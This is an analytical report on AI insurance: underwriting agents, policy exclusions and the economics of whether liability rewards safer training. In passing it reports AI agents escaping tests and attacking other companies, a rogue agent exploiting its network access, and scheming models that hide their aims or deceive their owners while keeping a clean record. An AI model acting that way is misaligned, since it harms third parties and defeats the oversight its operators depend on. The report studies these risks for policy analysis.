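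Suppose a company wants to insure an AI agent that approves refunds for online shops. The agent handles 200,000 requests a year and runs on a rented model. The figures are invented.

1. The insurer sends a questionnaire. It asks what the agent can do without human approval, what safeguards surround it, who is responsible for it and how well the staff understand it. Underwriters at Beazley, a British insurer, already ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.
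2. The insurer tests the agent, or makes the company do so. Testers give it 5,000 realistic refund requests. Separately, they play dishonest customers who try to trick it (red teaming) and switch off a database that it relies on to see how it copes (chaos testing).
3. The agent wrongly pays out on 10 of the 5,000 realistic requests, an error rate of 0.2%. Over a year that would mean 400 wrong refunds. Ten errors is a small sample, though, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 190 to 740.
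4. A wrong refund costs $500 on average, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year, with a range of roughly $95,000 to $370,000. Trout and colleagues describe test scores used in this way as "quasi-actuarial", because they stand in for the claims records from which insurers normally calculate a premium.
5. The insurer adds something for the uncertainty, its expenses and its profit, and quotes $400,000. It also offers a discount. If an employee approves every refund above $1,000, the average wrong refund falls to $200, the expected loss to $80,000 and the premium to $160,000.
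6. The policy comes with conditions. The company must bear the first $50,000 of losses, repeat the tests regularly and tell the insurer before it switches to another model. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

The company saves $240,000 a year on its premium by having someone check large refunds, so it will presumably do this if the checks cost less. An insurer that sets premiums this way may well improve how companies use agents. It doesn't need a long history of claims, which would be of little use if, as Trout and colleagues argue, agents change too quickly for old claims to predict new ones.

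A guarantee like Munich Re's would use the same measurements differently. If the company promised the shops an error rate of no more than 0.5%, and the agent got 0.8% of requests wrong over the year, it would have made 600 more errors than promised. At $500 each, the policy would pay $300,000.

The discount in this example is for a control around the model. A fault in the model's training would affect the premium only if it showed up in the tests. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of behaving disastrously on any request, there would be about a 0.5% chance of seeing that behaviour in 5,000 test requests.

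### Do insurers ask about training?

None of these public descriptions shows an insurer asking how a developer rewarded its model during training, for example whether graders read the model's written reasoning. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers choose customers based on the system's safeguards, the organisation's governance and knowledge of AI, and measured performance. An underwriter who followed these recommendations would learn almost nothing about how the refund agent's model came to behave as it does.

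Leung and colleagues found that the exact wording of policies is generally not public, and an application form could easily contain questions that the insurer's product pages don't mention. But most applicants could not answer a question about training, because a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic knows little more about how the developer trained it than the insurer does.

The closest thing to an exception is an endorsement (an addition to a standard policy) that the insurer AXA XL launched in October 2024. It covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models against poisoned data, breaches of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act, but it excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that cover is easier to write when the customer controls the model, because the underwriter can then verify the model's governance, testing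 and training data origin. Knowing the data's origin helps in a copyright dispute and could help rule out sabotage, but it would not show whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to hide things.

Questions about training would be most useful in the policies that frontier developers buy for themselves, because insurers could demand answers and the developers would have them. It is not known whether any insurer has demanded them. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said in June 2026 that developers restrict access to some of their most capable models, and that public benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish between the others. Insurers that cannot properly examine a model's behaviour are unlikely to have examined its training.

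Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise when an upstream model provider fails, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The exclusion is a sensible way for insurers to stay solvent, but it would leave uninsured some of the losses that depend most on how the provider trained its model.

### Exclusions from ordinary business policies

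General liability insurance covers a business against claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation in its advertising. Most American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since 1 January 2026, those forms have included optional exclusions for generative AI. The broader one, CG 40 47, removes cover for physical injury and advertising harms. CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising harms and similar personal injuries such as defamation.

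The choice between CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 could decide whether a developer's general liability insurer owed anything in the hospital case. The patients are claiming for physical injury, which CG 40 48 does not exclude. CG 40 47 would probably exclude their claims, since every claim about a generative model's behaviour arises from generative AI.

Individual insurers have gone further or asked for permission to do so. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation that AI was used could be enough to remove cover for the claim. One version applies to professional liability insurance and to directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI would probably lead to more claims over time, but that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion.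 Great American also asked for permission to exclude AI.

State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to an April 2026 report by the news site The Information, cited by CSIS. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in general liability filings across 49 states by mid-2026. These numbers overstate the loss of cover, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. The same Bloomberg Law article describes the rollout so far as limited, and according to a Hindustan Times article, an AIG spokesman said the company adopts the standard forms automatically. The head of broking at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere.

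For now, most insured AI risk is still covered by policies that neither mention nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover. Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk. CSIS credits a similar figure to a July report from AIUC. The two figures are probably the same estimate, since Aon employees are among Trout's co-authors.

CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, and they may well do so among small companies that cannot afford to use it uninsured. But exclusions could improve developers' incentives when they choose how to train AI. Silent cover is close to the worst arrangement for those incentives, because it creates moral hazard while the insurer has neither priced the risk nor set any conditions. An exclusion puts the loss back on the developer and restores whatever deterrence the law provides, though victims bear the loss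 if the developer cannot pay.

### Cyber policies after the summer of 2026

Cyber insurance covers lost business, legal costs, computer system repairs and similar losses after an attack. The market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Insurers then had to work out whether their policies would pay if an agent did more damage next time.

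Most policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorized access. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. This does not fit the requirement well, because there is no hacker and the agent had permission to be in the network. CSIS notes that a rogue agent's actions may also fall outside the cover altogether if the policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor.

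Reuters found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, and that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cover applied rather than taking AI out. QBE said it would still pay when an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. Some insurers were discussing exclusions for two situations:

- One AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations at once.
- An agent works as its designers intended but makes a costly decision on its own.

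Verisk is considering further standard exclusions as well, this time for agentic AI. CSIS says it was already drafting them in July.

An exclusion for losses at many organisations would apply to the hospital case, since the same planted code disables all the hospitals. Without the exclusion, the hospitals' cyber insurers might pay to restore the systems. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue, so these insurers might then sue the developer. They would have more money and technical knowledge than most patients. If cyber insurers adopt the exclusion, developers will face fewer plaintiffs with these resources.

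### Which threats have cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They compared 55 threats, mainly from catalogues that security specialists use, with 26 insurance items: 14 products marketed as covering AI, six ordinary types of policy, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged what the public material showed, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

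| Judgement | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | – |

The threats covered by the most insurance products are intellectual property infringement and inputs designed to fool a model, with nine products each. Hallucinations, leaks of sensitive information and data poisoning are each covered by eight. Leung and colleagues think such losses are relatively easy to insure because they happen roughly at random, often don't affect other customers and are capped by the contract.

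Most other threats fall into the silent group, including attacks that run up a company's computing bill and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. The broadest exclusion is W. R. Berkley's wording for executives and professionals, which applies to 39 of the 55 threats. Leung and colleagues count only three threats under Verisk's standard exclusion, but they coded it narrowly and warn that insurers could apply it to many more. No public product in the study covers the combined losses if a widely used model fails at many companies at once.

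Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the 52.7% is an upper limit, because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it or used a general phrase, such as "AI Agent Failure", that could plausibly include it. This helps explain why AIUC's policy appears to cover 44 of the 55 threats, more than any other product, though the policy itself might cover fewer. Bloomberg Law points out that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. An insurer could use that wording to contest almost any serious claim about a modern language model.

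The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, adapted earlier work by Aon to produce a map that shows less cover. According to CSIS, it compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 had cover available, nine had limited cover and 90 had none. One reason for the difference is that the map leaves out specialist AI policies. But the Geneva Association also treats many ordinary policies as excluding AI where Leung and colleagues treat them as silent on it, so even people who study these policies disagree about what they cover. The few claims that the Geneva Association marks as covered include injury and damage to tangible property, under general liability and product liability policies. CG 40 47 would remove cover for these claims.

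Scheming is not one of the 55 threats. The closest is probably "rogue agents", and a policy that covers an agent's failures might also cover an agent deceiving its owner. But the customer would usually be the business that used the agent, and it could recover at most $50 million.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In the share prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that individual insurers, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

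Anthropic also warned about less extreme cases. In extracts quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, it said its existing insurance may not be enough for claims over misuse by outsiders, its models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It added that it might be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. The filing's summary of risks, quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, makes the same point more briefly.

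Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over an omitted one. These warnings are therefore weak evidence of what insurers would refuse, and none of the quoted passages gives the amount of cover Anthropic holds. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) gives a more concrete sign of a shortfall, reporting that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Copyright infringement is a familiar kind of claim, and one of the two best-covered threats in Leung and colleagues' study.

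Sellers adds that Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive. This cover could affect training choices more than its size suggests, because it protects the people who make them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse cover if someone had reported a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement. In the hospital case, the managers who rejected the engineers' proposal might then have to pay for their own defence. That would be another reason, besides those described earlier, to keep safety concerns off the record.

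OpenAI has disclosed less. It filed its own listing documents confidentially in June, so the public cannot read them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). The best available figure is from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. That is six times the highest limit for a specialist policy and 1.5% of the damages in the hospital case. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more concerned about a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

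OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered paying large claims themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance that would draw on roughly $60 billion from investors. CSIS reports that both companies have also looked at setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the developer. A captive can buy reinsurance for part of the risk, and the reinsurer might insist on examining the developer's safeguards. The developer would still pay for losses from the risk the captive keeps, so it would have the same financial reason to prevent them as before, but no outside underwriter would offer it a lower premium on that risk for safer training.

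## Whether the saving can exceed the capability cost

Even if everyone knew how dangerous a model was and could see exactly how its developer trained it, the developer would still have to compare the cost of a safer training choice with what it saves in damages or premiums. The saving can be far smaller than the harm prevented, because a court cannot take more from a company than the company has.

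### The judgment-proof problem

The warehouse owner whose business was worth only $1 million was judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) found in a theoretical model that people in the owner's position take too little care. Shavell (2005) adds that they also engage in the dangerous activity too often. An AI developer could make both mistakes, by rejecting a safer way to train a model and by releasing a model that it should have withheld.

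Weil points out that once damages would bankrupt a developer, it has no financial reason to care about any further increase in the harm. A company that a $100 billion judgment would bankrupt loses the same amount in a $200 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so a training choice that made disasters ten times smaller but no less likely might save it nothing. A choice that made disasters less likely would keep at least some of its financial reward. This is one reason why the effect on incentives depends largely on the kind of precaution, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) argues.

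Trout describes an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that having few assets can also make care slightly cheaper for a company. If the company goes bankrupt, its victims take whatever it has left, so they bear part of the cost of precautions it has already paid for. But the discount is only as large as the chance of bankruptcy. For a developer with a 0.25% chance each year of a ruinous judgment, the discount on a $700 million precaution is $1.75 million.

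Companies respond to the limit on what they can lose, at least in industries that pollute. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) used state records to study what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas companies to put up a bond or similar security against environmental damage. Before that, a small company could escape much of the bill by going bankrupt. After the change, small companies did less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. An earlier study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that companies facing long-term hazards used small, separate firms to shield their assets from liability. Trout considers the environmental evidence strong.

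These studies show that the ability to pay affects how much care companies take, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in frontier AI. A small well operator may be unable to pay for ordinary clean-up, whereas a leading AI developer could pay for almost anything except an enormous disaster.

A company's debts can also reduce what its victims recover. Some New York taxi owners borrowed heavily against their medallions (the city licences that were often their main asset), which left less for the people their drivers injured. An AI developer that borrowed against its chips and data centres could likewise leave less for the people it harmed.

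### A worked example

For a training choice that makes a disaster less likely, the developer's saving is roughly:

yearly saving = q × Δp × min(L, A)

L is the size of the harm, and Δp is the fall in the yearly probability that it happens. q is the chance that a court would hold the developer liable, given the difficulties of proof in tort law. A is the most a plaintiff could collect on a judgment, and min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A.

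All the figures in this example are invented. A developer with revenue of $70 billion a year is considering a safer training method that would cost it 1% of that, or $700 million a year. The method would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.4% to 0.3%. If the disaster happened, there would be a 25% chance that a court held the developer liable.

The safer method saves society $1 billion a year (0.1% of $1 trillion), which is more than the method costs. If the developer could pay the full $1 trillion, it would save $250 million, because it would escape liability three times out of four. If a judgment could reach only $100 billion, it would save $25 million. Either way, the safer method costs the developer more than it saves.

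Insurance adds very little. A fair premium equals the insurer's expected payments, so the fair discount for the safer method is q × Δp multiplied by the policy limit. That is $500,000 a year on a $2 billion policy and $12,500 a year on a $50 million policy, the largest that specialist AI insurers sell.

| Source of the reward | Yearly saving | Share of the $700 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| Damages, if a court could reach $1 trillion | $250 million | 36% |
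| Damages, if a court could reach $100 billion | $25 million | 3.6% |
| Fair discount on a $2 billion policy | $500,000 | 0.07% |
| Fair discount on a $50 million policy | $12,500 | 0.002% |

When the harm is much larger than the developer's assets, the insurer's payment comes on top of everything the developer loses, so the two savings add up. With $100 billion in assets that a court could reach and a $2 billion policy, the developer saves $25.5 million a year. To give it the same incentive as a company that could pay the whole $1 trillion, insurers would have to cover the remaining $900 billion. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, their capital for absorbing losses, at around $1.1 trillion, so they would have to risk most of it on one AI company.

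### What would reverse the result

The developer breaks even when q × min(L, A) equals $700 billion, the $700 million cost divided by 0.1%. The next table changes one figure at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Figure | Value needed if a court could reach $1 trillion | Value needed if a court could reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly probability (0.1 point in the example) | 0.28 point | 2.8 points |
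| Chance of liability (25%) | 70% | None: even certain liability saves only $100 million |
| Capability cost ($700 million) | $250 million | $25 million |

A larger harm alone would not increase the developer's saving, because the developer could not pay for it. If the harm and the reachable assets both rose to $2.8 trillion, the developer would break even.

Of these figures, the capability cost could most easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The 1% is a guess, and no developer has published the cost of any of the four training choices. For this company, $250 million is about 31 hours of revenue and $25 million is about three hours. Keeping a model's written reasoning out of its reward might well cost less than that, while limiting long autonomous tasks would probably cost at least that much.

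The formula also assumes that the safer method leaves q unchanged, which may be wrong under a negligence rule. If a court would accept the method as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would also escape liability for the remaining 0.3% risk. A developer able to pay in full would then save its entire expected liability of 25% × 0.4% × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is more than the method costs. If a court could collect only $100 billion, the saving would be $100 million, and the developer would still reject the method.

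### How much a court could collect

According to Trout, the largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several, but he estimates that no company's total exceeds $20 billion, which he treats as the limit of commercial insurance. In the example, the fair discount on $20 billion of cover would be $5 million a year.

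He then asks which developers could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions in 2025. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because much of their value lay in algorithms, brands and staff, which a court cannot easily sell. The staff could also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Investors might have supplied the money for a judgment or rushed to sell their shares.

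Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem for the largest developers. This surprised him, because he and Weil had both argued that it was. But his conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion threshold. The harm in the example is fifty times larger, and a company with a few hundred billion dollars of net assets might be unable to pay for it.

Valuations are higher than net assets, but they are a rough guide to what victims could collect. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic at about $60 billion around the same time, and OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled since. These valuations depend largely on expected future profits, which the disaster might destroy. A developer valued at $1 trillion today could therefore be much closer to the $100 billion case by the time its victims win in court.

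If a court could reach the whole valuation, whether the saving exceeded the cost would depend on the ratio of valuation to revenue. OpenAI's valuation in early 2025 was about 75 times its latest annual revenue. With the probabilities in the example, a company worth $300 billion with revenue of $4 billion would save $75 million a year by choosing the safer method and lose $40 million, so it should choose it. The saving equals the cost when the valuation is 40 times revenue, and the developer in the example would need a valuation of $2.8 trillion to reach that ratio. A training choice that costs a fixed share of revenue becomes harder to justify on these grounds as a company's revenue grows relative to its valuation.

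### What catastrophic cover would cost

Insurers would charge much more than a fair premium for a risk like this. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the coverage limit each year for catastrophic AI cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and professional liability insurance for technology companies costs 0.3% to 3%. He expects insurers not to offer cover much above $500 million.

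If insurers nevertheless sold a $2 billion policy at those rates, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Waiving the entire premium in return for the safer method would save the developer at most $200 million, less than a third of what the method costs. No insurer would waive all of it, because the insurer would still face most of the risk.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a policy of this size will not be available soon. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. Catastrophes such as a loss of control over a model would need special arrangements.

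One such arrangement is a catastrophe bond, in which investors put up money, earn interest from the company seeking protection, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers, whose payments would vary with an independent index of their safety practices. It assumes investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. It adds four to six times that amount to compensate them for an unfamiliar risk, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the sum at stake each year.

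Such high prices increase the reward for safer training. If developers always paid five to seven times the expected loss, the $500,000 discount on $2 billion of cover would become $2.5 million to $3.5 million. A $2 billion policy would also pay out after disasters much smaller than $1 trillion, and the safer method might prevent some of those too. If it halved the whole 2% expected loss, the developer's payments would fall by $100 million to $140 million a year, still far below $700 million.

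The first bonds would be much smaller. AI Frontiers suggests that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year, which together would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. In the example, a developer that avoided the whole payment would recover one-seventieth of the capability cost. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but investors might be reluctant to buy the bonds because a disaster that cost bondholders their money would probably push down AI shares at the same time.

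All these prices are estimates for products that barely exist, and the real prices could be higher. Trout thinks the major developers could afford the premiums for about $2 billion of catastrophic cover. In the example, $200 million would be less than 0.3% of the company's revenue. A company that can afford this so easily may pay and train its models as before.

### Competition, short careers and rescue

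The 1% of revenue may understate the capability cost, because the leading developers are competing for a market their investors expect to be very large. Suppose the safer method delayed the next model and raised the chance of losing a $1 trillion business to a competitor by one percentage point. The expected cost would be $10 billion, far more than any saving in the example. The developer would count the whole amount, even though much of it would not be a loss to society, since customers would buy a similar product from another company.

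Competition rewards some kinds of safety. A model that invents facts loses customers, so a developer that fixes the problem can expect to earn more. Trout argues that work on preventing rare disasters brings no comparable advantage and that developers neglect it. His evidence includes OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers neglect such work, but it doesn't establish how much they should spend on it.

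A company that is losing money has a further reason to take risks. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of poor profits or damages. A firm that mainly fears damages may take more care than the basic judgment-proof model predicts, since bankruptcy would also cost its owners their future profits. A firm that mainly fears poor profits takes even less care than the basic model predicts, because spending on safety makes failure more likely. Trout thinks AI start-ups probably worry most about falling behind. Studies of other industries find that firms with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, although tight budgets could also explain this.

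Extra assets would not remove these pressures. One remedy for judgment-proof firms is to let only firms with a minimum level of assets carry on a dangerous activity. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out some firms that ought to operate. Trout doubts that minimum asset rules would change much in AI. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. That is only an intuition, but the example supports it. If an extra $80 billion raised the amount a court could reach from $100 billion to $180 billion, the yearly saving would rise only from $25 million to $45 million.

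Managers' careers are also short compared with the expected time between disasters. Over four years, the safer method in the example has only about a 0.4% chance of preventing a disaster, so a manager who left after four years would almost certainly see the cost every year and never see a benefit. Some managers may also treat a risk this small as zero, and Trout notes that start-up founders tend to be especially optimistic. Insurance can help because a premium turns a distant loss into an annual bill. But underwriters can have short careers too, and some have an incentive to sell as much cover as possible now and leave the claims to their successors.

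Finally, a developer may expect the government to rescue it. American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as critical to national security and the economy, so developers might not believe a promise never to help a failing one. If the developer in the example thought there was a 50% chance that the government would pay the judgment and leave its owners unharmed, the most it could save on damages would fall from $250 million to $125 million. The government could also help with cheap loans, contracts or emergency services.

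It is hard to say how much help to expect from the government. The companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but Trout looked briefly at the case and found that the government's generosity seemed quite limited.

### What the owners could lose without a judgment

The formula leaves out losses that no court imposes, and these could be very large. A company's owners can lose its full value even though victims may be unable to collect that much. Suppose investors value the developer in the example at $1 trillion, but a court could collect only $100 billion. If a ruinous judgment made the shares worthless, the owners would lose the whole $1 trillion, so the reduction in that risk is worth $250 million a year to them rather than $25 million.

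The shares could also fall sharply even without a court judgment, because customers might leave and regulators might intervene. The public and regulators turned against the nuclear industry in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and in Japan after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

Suppose an AI disaster would destroy half the developer's value even if the developer won every lawsuit, and all of it if the developer lost. After a disaster, the owners would face a 25% chance of losing $1 trillion and a 75% chance of losing $500 billion, for an average loss of $625 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage point would therefore be worth $625 million a year to them. That is just short of the $700 million cost, so a slightly cheaper training method would pay for itself.

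However, the owners would get most of this reward, $500 million a year, even if nobody could sue them. The prospect of damages adds only $125 million. It adds less when the developer would lose more from the disaster itself, because less is then left for a court to take.

Competitors would share the damage to the industry's reputation. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed for a settlement because the case was hurting all of them. Each AI developer therefore has a reason to leave the expense of safer training to the others, as it does with safety research.

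Trout also points out that a backlash and a bailout are to some extent alternatives. How much a developer is willing to pay for safer training may therefore depend partly on which it expects from the government after a disaster.

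## Why insurers cannot price rare misalignment from claims records

To reward one of the four training choices with a lower premium, an insurer would need to know how much the choice reduces the expected loss. For most risks, it would estimate this from past claims. A motor insurer can compare the crash rates of drivers who did and didn't take a safety course, and set a discount to match. Rare misalignment meets almost none of the conditions this method depends on.

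### How an actuary sets a premium

Actuaries, the statisticians who work out insurance prices, start from two averages. Frequency is how often a policyholder makes a claim, and severity is how much a claim costs. Multiplying them gives the expected loss. The insurer then adds a loading, which pays for its expenses and profit and protects it if its estimates are wrong:

premium = frequency × severity + loading

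Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery vans. Last year they had 500 crashes, at an average cost of $8,000. The frequency is 5%, so the expected loss is $400 per van. The insurer adds a loading of $300, which makes the premium $700. It expects to pay out 57% of its premium income in claims. This share is the loss ratio, and Trout puts the usual target between 40% and 60%.

Five hundred crashes are enough for a good estimate. Only about one year in 20 would the yearly count differ by more than about 45 through chance alone, so the insurer's estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than a tenth. Pricing is also easier because next year's vans will be much like last year's, one crash rarely causes another, and no crash costs a thousand times the average.

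Insurance theorists have checklists of such conditions, most of them based on one that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Leung and colleagues reduce Berliner's list to six conditions. Losses must be random, independent of each other and limited in size, and it must be possible to assess how likely and how large they are. The premium must suit both insurer and policyholder, and policyholders must not cause losses on purpose. According to CSIS, a 2025 Geneva Association assessment found that generative AI fails outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry (the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does).

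### What a clean record proves

AI insurers have little claims history. Leung and colleagues found no published claims data for any specialist AI policy. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re has sold its guarantee for longer but doesn't publish the losses from it. The records of ordinary insurers are incomplete too. A study by the insurer Allianz Commercial, summarised in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), found that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss on current claims data. But insurers may file an AI loss under cyber, product liability or crime, and perhaps nobody will notice that AI was involved.

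Public incident reports are more plentiful than claims records, but an insurer can't use them to work out how many of its customers will claim. A companion study to Leung and colleagues' survey matched its 55 threats to 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products expressly covered model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), which had no recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Some of this gap may come from the reporting, since a fake video of a company's finance director is more likely to make news than a slow decline in accuracy.

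For catastrophic scheming, the record is empty. An empty record still contains some information, and it is easy to work out how much.

Let p be the chance that a given developer suffers a disaster in a given year, and suppose the years are independent. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually set the limit of believable luck at 5%, so the largest p that fits the record satisfies:

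(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an insurer that sees no losses in 100 developer-years (one developer operating for one year is one developer-year) can be 95% confident that a developer's yearly risk of a loss is below 3%. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 loss-free developer-years, which six developers would take 500 years to accumulate.

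Even this is optimistic, because the years are not independent. If the leading developers train their models in similar ways, the models may share the same hidden fault, and a year without incidents at all six is little more evidence of safety than a year without incidents at one. A scheming model that was waiting for a better opportunity would also produce a clean record.

### How many disasters it would take to prove a training choice works

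An insurer that wants to offer a discount needs more than a ceiling on the risk. It has to know that developers using the safer method have fewer disasters than the others. Suppose the true yearly risks are 0.2% with ordinary training and 0.1% with the safer method, so the method halves the danger. The standard formula for the number of developer-years needed in each group is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

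Using 1.645 limits the chance of rewarding a useless method to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a useful one. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the squared difference the insurer hopes to see. With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.001, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 18,500 developer-years per group.

With three developers in each group, the comparison would take more than 6,000 years and require about 37 disasters among developers with ordinary training and 18 or 19 among the rest. Testing the method in the earlier money example, which cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.3%, would take about 43,000 developer-years in each group.

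An insurer doesn't need scientific proof to set a price, but even a looser standard requires more claims data than anyone could collect. If the insurer accepted a 20% chance of rewarding a useless method and a 50% chance of missing a useful one, it would still need about 2,100 developer-years per group to tell whether a training choice works.

### Models change before the claims arrive

Insurers usually sell liability cover for a year at a time, but the AI systems a customer uses can change within that year. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos in April 2026, and by September CSIS was already discussing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A one-year policy that began in April would still have had months to run. Bloomberg Law advises customers to check whether a policy covers only the systems they have today or also the more autonomous ones they may deploy before it expires. An insurer faces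 the same uncertainty about future systems when it sets the price.

By the rule of three, a model's record of six months without a disaster rules out only a rate above six disasters a year (3 divided by 0.5 years). Pooling the records of older models gives more years of data, but the result applies to the new model only if it is about as dangerous as they were. Old records become a worse guide when a developer adopts a training method intended to make the new model less dangerous.

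Some harms also reach insurers long after the mistake that caused them. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. Trout explains that delays like this make experience rating fail, because it adjusts each customer's premium according to that customer's past claims. A developer whose model hid its aims for three years would receive discounts throughout that time because it had no claims on record.

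### Why customers of one model are not separate risks

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses against mistakes by their AI agents. Each business has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, so expected losses are $10 million a year. The insurer charges each business $20,000 a year and collects $20 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed premiums in fewer than two years out of every thousand.

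Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the losses come from a flaw in that model. Each business still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the expected total is still $10 million. But on average, all 1,000 businesses claim in one year out of 100, and none claim in the other years. In the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion, which is 50 years of premiums. More customers make this accumulation risk worse, because with 2,000 of them the bad year would cost $2 billion and be just as likely.

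Insurers limit their hurricane losses partly by covering houses in different places. This works less well for AI because businesses in almost every country and industry are adopting the same few models at once. Leung and colleagues add that a storm comes from outside and has a measurable strength, whereas a faulty model has no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that a more ordinary failure, an outage at one large technology provider in November 2025, caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion.

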